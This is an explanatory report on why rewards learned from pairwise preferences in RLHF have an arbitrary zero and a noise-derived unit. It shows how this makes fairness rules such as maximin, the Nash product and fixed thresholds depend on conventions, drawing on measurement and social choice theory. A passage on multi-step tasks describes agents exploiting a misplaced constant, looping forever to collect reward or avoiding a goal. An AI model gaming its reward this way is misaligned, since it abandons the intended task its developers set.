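# The zero point of rewards learned from preferences, and the fairness claims that depend on it

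## Rewards learned from comparisons, and the scales numbers can be on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators see two responses to the same request and say which they prefer. A developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each response a number. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a helpful tone.

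A developer who has separate scores for several groups of people may also want to know which group a response serves worst, or whether a response is good enough for everybody. The answers depend on where zero lies on each group's scale, and choices between pairs of responses don't determine that.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods the company reused for ChatGPT, made this procedure standard. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors. They fine-tuned the language model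 GPT-3 on examples of good answers that the contractors had written. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of a large set of prompts, and the reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons in each ranking, 36 for a ranking of nine. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

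Training recipes have grown since then and now combine preference training with other stages, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Reward models learned from preferences still matter where no such check exists. For example, Lambert describes how the final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined the two kinds of reward.

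To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first set it out in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

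P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The last expression is the logistic function of d. When the rewards are equal, d is 0 and the probability is one half. When A has a reward of 5 and B a reward of 3, d is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or 0.88. Rewards of 105 and 103 would give the same probability, because d would still be 2.

A reward model learns by doing this calculation in reverse, from choices to rewards. If someone picks A over B 88 times in 100, the odds are 88 to 12, and the natural logarithm of those odds, about 2, is the difference between the two rewards. The size of the difference therefore comes from how consistently people choose, not from any report of how strongly they feel. In practice, the developer adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is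 the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice.

That loss depends only on the difference d, so it is, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, "invariant to shifts in reward". They could therefore add a constant to every score, and they chose the one that gave the contractors' demonstrations an average score of zero. This was a sensible convention, but no annotator had judged the demonstrations to be worth nothing, and another constant would have fitted the same choices equally well.

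The final step needs one more quantity. A policy, in this setting, is the language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A policy that chases reward without limit tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers penalise it for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. They maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy),

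where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers still work from this objective: *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) pairs it with the same Bradley-Terry loss. If someone adds 3 to every reward, the objective rises by 3 for every policy, and the best policy remains the best. For a developer with a single reward model, then, the position of zero is mere housekeeping.

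### Scales, origins and units

The theory behind this came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years in the 1930s, but its members could not agree on what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave them as useful as before.

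An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any other increasing series of numbers would represent the same ranking.

Celsius temperature is on an interval scale, where differences have meaning but zero is arbitrary. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against thinking that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2. Ratios of differences stay the same after conversion. Warming from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is twice the change from 15 to 30, and in Fahrenheit these changes are 54 and 27 degrees.

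Length is on a ratio scale. Its zero means no length at all, and a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, explain the contrast with everyday temperature by what the measurer is free to choose. The measurer chooses only the unit (the size of one step) for length, but also chooses the origin (the point labelled zero) for temperature.

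Stevens held that a scale is not a ratio scale if one can add a constant to all its values and it still does everything it did before. Bradley-Terry rewards are not on a ratio scale, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Calling a response with a reward of 4 "twice as good" as one with a reward of 2 is therefore the same mistake as calling 60 degrees twice as hot as 30 degrees.

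But the unit of these rewards is less arbitrary than the Celsius degree. Doubling every reward turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98, and annotators' choices could be inconsistent with that new prediction. The unit comes from how inconsistent people's choices are. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone described much the same kind of scale for qualities such as the quality of handwriting. He used the spread of an observer's judgements as his unit and set zero at the value of any one specimen, "since the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary".

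Converting rewards to a ratio scale does not give them a useful zero. In an equivalent form of the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive strength, equal to exp(r), and the chance of preferring one item to another is its share of their combined strength. Strengths are on a ratio scale, and the ratio of two strengths is the odds of choosing one item over the other. However, Hamilton and colleagues show that the choices determine strengths only up to multiplication by a constant. Adding 3 to every reward, for example, multiplies every strength by about 20. A strength of zero would belong to a response that nobody ever prefers to anything, with a reward of minus infinity, so it is no use as a reference point for real responses.

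An arbitrary zero can sometimes be replaced by one that isn't arbitrary. Temperature also has an absolute scale, the Kelvin scale, on which 60 degrees Celsius is about 10 per cent hotter than 30. But physicists found the zero of that scale through a theory of heat, and could not have found it just by taking more readings with a Celsius thermometer.

### Two groups and three responses

Moving the zero point of a single reward model shifts all its scores by the same amount. But developers who want to account for disagreement between people may want several reward models. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed why with film reviews. A majority of their annotators wanted positive sentiment and cared little about length, while a minority wanted concise text and was indifferent to sentiment. After training on a single reward fitted to everyone's choices, a language model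 wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise. Their remedy begins by fitting a separate reward model to each group.

The following example, used throughout this report, shows what happens to the zero point when there are two reward models. Two groups score three responses to one prompt. Both groups will receive the same response, so someone must choose exactly one. Real policies randomise, but this example doesn't allow lotteries between responses. With group 1's score first, the fitted rewards are A = (5, 1), B = (3, 2) and C = (1, 3).

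| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders. Group 1 scores A two points higher than B, so a member of group 1 prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Group 2 scores B one point higher than A, so a member of group 2 prefers B to A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Group 1's scores are further apart because its preferences are more consistent.

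Pooling the two groups' choices would hide their disagreement. If each group supplied half the comparisons, annotators would choose A over B about 57 per cent of the time, the average of group 1's 88 per cent and group 2's 27 per cent. A single reward model fitted to those choices would score A about 0.3 higher than B, which describes neither group. Fitting a separate model to each group preserves the disagreement, but each model has its own zero.

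Adding 3 to all of group 2's scores gives the last column of the table. B now has 5 and A has 4, so the difference is still 1 and the probability that group 2 prefers B to A is still 0.73. Group 2 also still prefers C to B with probability 0.73, and C to A with probability 0.88. Group 1's probability is still 0.88 because its scores have not changed. Comparing these three responses therefore cannot provide evidence for one column over the other, however many comparisons an annotator makes.

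A separate shift adds a constant to each group's scores, and the two constants may differ. A common shift adds the same constant to everyone's scores, so it preserves the gap between the groups. Under response A, for example, a common shift of 3 changes the scores from 5 and 1 to 8 and 4, and group 2 is still 4 points behind group 1. A separate shift can change which group is ahead. Under response B, group 2 trails group 1 by 2 to 3, but adding 3 to group 2's scores alone puts it ahead by 5 to 3. Larger changes are just as consistent with the choices. Adding 5 to group 2's original scores puts it ahead of group 1 under all three responses, and subtracting 3 puts it behind under all three.

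The training procedure allows each group's scores to be shifted separately, because each reward model learns from its own group's choices and no annotator in either group has compared their own satisfaction with that of someone in the other. Separate shifts can change which response is chosen. Maximin, the rule of choosing the response that gives the worst-off group the highest score, selects B from the original scores and A after the shift.

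Some statements stay true wherever the two groups' zeros are placed. For example, moving from A to B lowers group 1's score by 2 and raises group 2's by 1, although a point may not mean the same to both groups. But whether group 2 is worse off than group 1 under B depends on where the zeros are. Stevens used the same standard to decide which statistics suit which scale, requiring a result to hold after any change the scale permits.

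There may well be a fact about how well each response serves group 2, which an arbitrary constant in the scores cannot change, just as a cup of tea has a definite temperature whatever the thermometer's markings. But two sets of scores that disagree about which group is doing badly can fit the same annotators' choices equally well, so those choices can't show which set is right. This raises the question of which statements about who is worse off are meaningful.

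## What comparisons fix about a reward and what they leave free

In the example of the two groups there was only one prompt, and group 2's two sets of scores differed by a single constant. A real preference dataset covers many prompts, which leaves more freedom. Write r(x, y) for one person's reward for response y to prompt x. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model only ever uses differences such as r(x, A) − r(x, B). Now add to every reward a number C(x) that can depend on the prompt but not on the response:

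[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves every predicted probability the same. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states that each reward model therefore belongs to a family of models, one for every choice of C(x), that fit the comparisons equally well. Each person's reward thus has one free constant per prompt. Comparisons across prompts could tie these constants together, but annotators don't usually compare responses to different prompts, such as a good soup recipe and a good explanation of a tax form.

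Within a prompt, the comparisons must also link the responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) treats responses as points and draws a line between any two that annotators have compared. If the lines connect all the points and some set of scores fits the choices exactly, that set is unique up to one additive constant. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to fix the gap between A and C. If nobody had compared C with anything, C would have a free constant of its own.

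Developers often care about a policy's average performance over many prompts, so they take its value to a person to be the average reward of its responses. If the prompts come from a fixed distribution that the policy can't influence, the constants add the average of C(x) to every policy's value. Suppose that two prompts are equally common, and someone adds 3 to a person's rewards on one and subtracts 10 on the other. Every policy's value to that person falls by 3.5. Averaging therefore leaves one free constant per person, rather than one for each prompt. This only works if the developer averages over prompts before combining the results across people. A developer who looks for the worst-off group on each prompt separately still has a free constant for each person on every prompt.

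### Why the constant cancels in ordinary training

A constant that varies by prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, just as a single constant does, and the formula for the best policy shows why. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives it as

best policy(y | x) = reference policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the rewards multiplies every numerator by exp(C(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel.

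Group 2's rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the exponentials of the rewards are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the best policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding 3 to each reward, to give 4, 5 and 6, makes all three exponentials about 20 times larger and leaves the probabilities the same. Doubling the rewards to 2, 4 and 6 changes the probabilities to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, the same effect as halving β.

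Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which treats all rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as one class. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which extends the method to several objectives, restates why this is safe: rewards in the same class predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Each class has exactly one member of the form

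β × log(policy(y | x) / reference policy(y | x)).

The formula leaves no constant to choose, but its zero point depends on the reference policy, and so on what the model tended to write before preference training. A response has a reward of zero when it is exactly as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. In the example, group 2's rewards become −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. If the reference policy had instead given A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, the same preferences would have produced rewards of −0.59, 0.41 and 1.41, moving B from below zero to above it.

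### Where a trained model's zero comes from

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, so something must set its constants. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single number, as *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes. If that layer has a bias term b, it adds b to every output, including both scores in a comparison. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen response's score and +(1 − p) with respect to the other's. Since b is added to both scores, the slope with respect to b is the sum of these two, which is zero. The comparisons therefore never move b from its starting value, although weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, may shrink it.

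Training does change the other parameters to widen or narrow the gaps between responses, and as a side effect this can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with different constants. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained sets of five reward models and combined their scores, hoping that the models would not all make the same mistakes. They point out that the median or minimum of the scores is meaningless if the models have different constants.

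Their remedy was to add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. If annotators compare A, B and C equally often, the penalty puts zero at the average of the three responses, which moves group 2's scores from 1, 2 and 3 to about −1, 0 and 1. If the dataset had also included a much worse fourth response, 7 points below A, the average would have been lower, and the penalty would have left A, B and C at about 1, 2 and 3, all above zero.

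Other conventions put zero elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) recentres each reward model so that the initial policy has an average reward of zero. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescaled the rewards every 100,000 steps to have an average of zero and a fixed spread across its stored annotated clips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average reward of the current policy's responses to the same prompt, to stabilise training. That zero moves as the policy improves, so a response that scored above zero early in training may score below it later.

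| Source of the convention | What has a reward of zero | Constants fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | The average demonstration by a contractor | One overall |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | The initial policy's average output | One overall |
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | The average over stored clips | One overall |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Roughly the average response compared | One per prompt |
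| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | The current policy's average response | One per prompt |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | A response as probable as under the reference policy | One per prompt |

Subtracting one number from all the scores fixes their overall average but does not change the differences in level that training happened to produce between prompts. None of the conventions relies on an annotator judging that some response is worth zero. Whether centring makes different people's scores comparable is a separate question.

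The position of zero can still affect how training proceeds. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that with limited data, a large positive shift in the reward keeps the policy close to familiar responses, while a small one lets it explore more. A simple learning algorithm makes a sampled response more probable if its reward is positive and less probable if it is negative, so a shift changes which responses it tries next. Popular algorithms avoid most of this effect by subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. One of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which removes the unit as well as the zero. Kim and colleagues' main experiments compare whole training methods rather than varying only the shift, so they do not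 show how large its effect is.

### Tasks with many steps

So far each response has had a single reward. A robot or a game-playing agent collects a reward at every step, and annotators compare short clips of its behaviour. Researchers usually assume that the annotators' choices depend on the sum of the rewards in each clip. If both clips have n steps, adding a constant c to the reward for each step adds nc to both sums, and the nc cancels as before. But the agent's total reward for an episode rises by c times the number of steps in the episode. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, the constant can change what it should do.

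*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal, where the episode ends. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it should take the shortest route. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equally long clips support both rewards equally. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every total and doesn't change which behavior is best.

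In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider what happens if people judge clips by something other than summed reward. An agent may lose 2 points in each of two clips, but move towards the goal in one and wander off in the other. Most people would prefer the clip where it moves towards the goal. They suggest that people respond to something closer to the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best action available in that situation. The best action has an advantage of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one.

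If developers fit a reward to such choices, they are using an estimate of the advantage as a reward. The exact advantage would be harmless, because the most an agent could collect is zero, by taking the best action at every step. But comparisons don't reveal the constant, so the estimate for the best action may be slightly above or below zero. If a loop earns a total slightly above zero, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing. If every loop earns a negative total, the agent has an incentive to finish even when it should carry on.

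Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that maximised the total of the estimates with one that took the action with the highest estimate, a choice that a constant doesn't affect. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best circular route's total, together with whether the right behaviour was to finish, predicted which agent did better. They partly fixed the problem by adding endless zero-reward steps after the end of each episode and including these steps in the clips that the simulated annotator compared. The constant then applies to fewer steps in a clip where the episode ends early, so comparing that clip with one where the episode continues provides evidence about the constant. This brought the estimates for the best actions closer to zero, but not all the way.

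This problem mostly does not arise for language models when developers give one reward to each complete response. It returns if they reward individual words, steps of reasoning or turns of a conversation, and comparisons then leave more than a constant undetermined. Let g be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the text written so far, and equals 0 at the end of the response. A developer could add to each step's reward the value of g at the start of the step minus its value at the end. Over a complete response the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward changes only by the value of g for the prompt, which is the same for both responses being compared. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that such changes leave preferences intact if the compared responses begin in the same state and run to the end.

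Kim and colleagues describe the whole class of step-by-step rewards that have the same best policy. With the letters changed to match those used here, each has the form

r(s, a) = β × log(best policy(a | s) / reference policy(a | s)) + g(s) − γ × (expected g of the next state),

where s is the state, a is the next piece of output, and γ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. With only one step there is no next state, and g(s) is just the free constant for the prompt. With more steps, g can shift the apparent value of every intermediate state without changing the best policy.

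The formula also shows why the constant in the grid world was dangerous. Without discounting, adding c to every step would require a g that falls by c at each step and reaches zero at the end, so g must equal c times the number of steps remaining. If one route from a square takes 4 steps and another takes 10, g would have to equal both 4c and 10c at that square, which is impossible. Adding the constant is then not one of the harmless changes, although comparisons of equally long clips still cannot detect it.

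### Where the unit comes from

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of learned rewards is not as free as their zero, because doubling all the rewards changes the predicted probabilities. People often describe the two as equally free. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* refers to "arbitrary scale and offset", and the Atari paper calls the scale arbitrary because the reward model sees only comparisons.

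The model gets its unit from an assumption about noise. One way to derive it is to suppose that, at the moment of choice, a person's value for each response is its true value plus a random error, and that the person picks the higher total. For a particular bell-like distribution of errors, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula sets the spread of the errors in advance: the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.8. One point of reward is therefore a little over half a standard deviation of noise. If a person's errors are really s times as large, the probability of choosing A over B becomes the logistic function of

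(value of A − value of B) / s.

The choices determine this ratio but not its two parts. Doubling both the values and the noise changes nothing that anyone could observe.

More consistent choosers therefore get larger scores, whatever the reason for their consistency. Suppose two people prefer A to B equally strongly. One reads carefully and chooses A 88 per cent of the time, while the other skims and chooses it 62 per cent of the time. The fitted gap between A and B is 2 points for the first person and half a point for the second. Xing makes the same argument with a multiplier for attention. If an annotator is equally attentive in every comparison, the fitted reward is the true reward times that multiplier. Enough data would identify the unit, but only if we assume that the noise is fixed. Other data, such as how much each person would pay for the better response, might help separate strength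 of preference from care in choosing.

Uneven attention is a worse problem, because it can also make the order wrong. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily notice the difference between B and C but tend to miss the others. They choose A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time each, and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's high win rate against C raises its score. No set of scores in this model can match all three percentages. Xing found signs of similar inconsistency, beyond what chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers.

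### Choices without noise

Without noise in people's choices, comparisons don't fix the reward's unit at all. If everyone chooses A over B every time, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of A and B grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a version of this problem. Its synthetic labels always favoured the response that a large "gold" reward model scored higher, which gave the smaller models trained on them a misleading scale. The paper corrected this by rescaling the smaller models' outputs using labels that expressed degrees of confidence.

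Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough for decisions that involve risk. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is better on average if the prize is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In either case, a person who compares outcomes without error will rank the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss.

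Covering many different requests with one policy raises the same difficulty. Suppose a language model can answer in three ways and must use the same one for three queries it can't tell apart. The first way has utilities of 1, 1 and 0 on the three queries, the second has 0, 0 and 1, and the third has 0.9 on each. The third has the highest total, 2.7. If its utility were only 0.1 on each query, its total would be 0.3, far below the first way's 2. It would still come second on every query, so the rankings would be identical in both cases.

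Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) generalize an example of this kind into a theorem in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained language model as a set of N strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each query. Even if the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons between the strategies' answers to every query, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm there is some utility function for which the best model the developer could have trained has a higher average utility than the model the algorithm produces, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √N. The theorem applies when queries far outnumber both the strategies and the internal states that the model uses to tell queries apart.

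That factor is a ratio of average utilities, so its size depends on where zero is set. The theorem fixes the zero by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to every utility would bring the ratio close to 1 without changing any comparison. The developer can still end up with the wrong model wherever zero is set. The theorem also concerns the worst utility function for each algorithm, so it does not predict a typical loss.

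Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that this problem arises in practice. They argue that strategies such as checking and correcting one's work are often useful second choices, and that comparisons undervalue them. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of an annotator to compare two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Only one answer in each pair backtracked to reconsider earlier steps, and the model chose the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

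Noise in the choices can help the developer if it follows the usual Bradley-Terry formula, since the choices then reveal differences in utility. Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone can rely on it, because the relation between noise and strength of preference is unknown and hard to check. They also prove that another relation, in which the probability of choosing A over B is A's utility divided by the sum of both utilities, would not help. Under this relation, multiplying all the utilities for one query by 10 changes no probability, so each query has a free unit instead of a free zero, and the choices can't show which queries matter most. The worst-case factor then grows in proportion to N. A few direct judgements of preference strength would help much more, because a method from voting theory can keep the factor below a fixed limit using a number of them proportional to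 the square of log N.

### Pooling people who differ

Fitting a single reward to a mixed population adds another distortion. In the two-group example, A's average lead over B is 0.5 points, but the model fitted to the pooled choices gave a lead of only about 0.3. A probability can't rise above 1, so the stronger a preference already is, the less the choices change when it gets stronger.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that pooling comparisons from people with different preferences can reverse which response scores higher. Suppose that 70 per cent of people value a response 1 point above the alternative and 30 per cent value it 10 points below, for an average of −2.3. The first group chooses the response 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so it wins about 51 per cent of all comparisons and the pooled model scores it above the alternative.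 It would still win if the minority valued it 1,000 points below. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with normally distributed differences between responses, Aouad and colleagues prove that the pooled fit has the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs of responses, where p is the probability that the person chooses one of the two. On a single pair, someone who chooses one response 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.24, and someone who chooses it 98 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.02.

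Their alternative, the sign estimator, ignores the size of majorities and fits scores that agree with as many choices as possible. It recovers the order of the population's average utilities if individual deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. In simulations that used artificial personas modelled on real people and did not impose symmetry, it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, and reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of preference from 63 to 41 degrees.

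But the sign estimator does not fix the 70–30 example. That population is far from symmetric, and the response wins a narrow majority, so the estimator also ranks it higher. The estimator also leaves the unit undetermined, because it recovers an order or a direction but no sizes.

Aouad and colleagues assume that rejecting everything on offer, the outside option, has a utility of zero for everyone. Ranking responses by average utility does not require this assumption, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every response's average by the same amount. The ranking does depend on the units. If the minority's 10 points reflected only more careful choosing, and their feelings were no stronger than the majority's, the average would favour the response after all.

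## Which rules for combining people's scores survive a change of zero

A developer needs to know where each person's zero lies to apply maximin, but not to rank responses by their average reward. In the 1970s, economists working in social choice theory worked out more generally which ways of combining people's scores depend on the position of zero. Social choice theory studies how to turn individuals' preferences or welfare into a ranking for a whole group.

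Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory in 1951 by proving that no rule for ranking options on a group's behalf meets four modest-looking conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, and it must put A above B if everyone prefers A. Its ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two options. Nobody may be a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants. In 1970 Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to a lack of information, since Arrow's rules use only each person's order of preference, and proposed rules that use numerical scores instead.

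But scores can contain more detail than the available information supports. Sen's method is therefore to list the changes to the scores that carry no information, then accept a rule only if it ranks the options the same way before and after each change. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, and Kevin Roberts helped develop this method. For example, if group 2's zero is arbitrary, (5, 1) and (5, 4) describe the same response, so the choice between them shouldn't affect the ranking.

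Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out three assumptions that make the method easier to apply. The rule must work for all possible scores, two options must rank equally if each person's score is the same for both, and the ranking of two options must not depend on the scores of a third. Together, these assumptions imply that the rule ranks options only by their lists of scores, such as (5, 1) and (3, 2).

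### Seven rules and four changes of scale

In the two-group example, response A scores (5, 1) and response B scores (3, 2). The table below shows the value of each response under seven rules, with higher numbers better in every row.

| Rule | Quantity compared | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total score | 6 | 5 |
| Maximin | Lowest score | 1 | 2 |
| Leximin | Lowest score, then the next lowest to break ties | 1, then 5 | 2, then 3 |
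| Nash product | Scores multiplied together | 5 | 6 |
| Isoelastic mean | Here, the sum of the square roots | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| Kolm-Pollak | Minus the sum of exp(−γ × score), here with γ = 1 | −0.37 | −0.19 |
| Fixed threshold | Number of groups that score at least 2 | 1 | 2 |

The square root belongs to the isoelastic family, which raises each score to a power before averaging. A power of 1 gives the same ranking as the sum, powers close to 0 give nearly the same ranking as the Nash product, and large negative powers approach maximin. A Kolm-Pollak rule also moves from the sum towards maximin as γ grows. The isoelastic rules, including the Nash product, and Kolm-Pollak are all forms of concave aggregation, because they give more weight to gains at low levels than at high levels.

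The next table shows which rankings stay the same under which changes. The rows for the Nash product and the isoelastic means cover only the case where all scores are positive. The table omits isoelastic rules that are equivalent to a rule in another row.

| Rule | Separate shifts | Common shift | Common rescaling | Separate rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
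| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isoelastic means | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kolm-Pollak | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed threshold | No | No | No | No |

**Separate shifts.** The sum ranks responses in the same order as the average, so separate shifts don't change its ranking. Adding 3 to group 2's scores turns A into (5, 4) and B into (3, 5). Maximin then switches to A, as before, and so does leximin. The Nash product also switches to A, which scores 20 against B's 15, and so does Kolm-Pollak, where A scores −0.03 and B −0.06. Both groups now reach the threshold of 2 under either response, so the threshold rule ranks A and B equally.

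A common shift adds the same constant to everyone's scores, which doesn't change who is lowest. In a Kolm-Pollak rule, adding c multiplies every total by exp(−γc), which preserves the order. But the Nash product, which ranks B first on the original scores, ranks A first by 32 to 30 if everyone's scores rise by 3. If everyone's scores fall by 1, A becomes (4, 0) and B becomes (2, 1), and the sum of square roots switches from ranking A first to ranking B first, by 2.41 to 2. Raising all the scores by 1 lifts group 2 to the threshold under A. Since a common shift is one kind of separate shift, any rule whose ranking can change under a common shift can also change under separate shifts.

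Multiplying all scores by the same positive number k multiplies totals and minimums by k, the product of two scores by k², and the sum of square roots by √k, so rankings based on these measures don't change. But dividing all scores by 4 makes the Kolm-Pollak rule rank A higher, at −1.07 against −1.08, and doubling them brings group 2 up to the threshold under A.

Multiplying only one group's scores by a positive number k multiplies every Nash product by k, so the Nash ranking stays the same. The other rankings can change. Tripling group 2's scores moves B ahead of A under the sum, with totals of 9 and 8. Quadrupling them moves A ahead under maximin and leximin, because its lowest score is now 4 and B's is 3. It also moves B ahead under the sum of square roots, by 4.56 to 4.24.

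Maximin and the Nash product both fail when the groups' zeros shift separately. Maximin needs only a common origin, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which score is lowest. The Nash product needs an absolute zero, because it depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B cuts group 1's score by 40 per cent and doubles group 2's, and 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, so B wins. After a common shift of 3, the same move cuts group 1's score by 25 per cent and raises group 2's by 25 per cent. Now 0.75 × 1.25 is less than 1, so A wins, although the gap between the groups is unchanged.

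A fixed threshold also needs an absolute zero, and usually a unit as well, since "at least 2" means two units above a particular point. If the threshold is zero, the unit doesn't matter, because changing it never changes a score's sign. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, says that one can assign zero to an independent norm if one can compare people's welfare with it. Such a norm is a welfare level with its own significance, such as the level at which adding another person to the population becomes desirable.

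A common origin does not make maximin usable if the groups' units can differ. Suppose that adding the same amount to everyone's scores, or rescaling each group's scores separately, leaves the information in them unchanged. If we double group 2's scores, add 6 to everyone's, and then halve group 2's, group 1's scores rise by 6 and group 2's by 3, so the groups have shifted by different amounts. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, in general, allowing both kinds of change rules out every comparison between people. This does not happen under an absolute zero, because adding 6 to everyone's scores is not allowed. In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note that separate rescaling by itself still leaves people with a common zero, which might stand for each person's worst outcome.

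### Which rules the axioms leave

The table shows whether each listed rule survives the permitted changes. The theorems give every rule that survives them and also satisfies a few other axioms.

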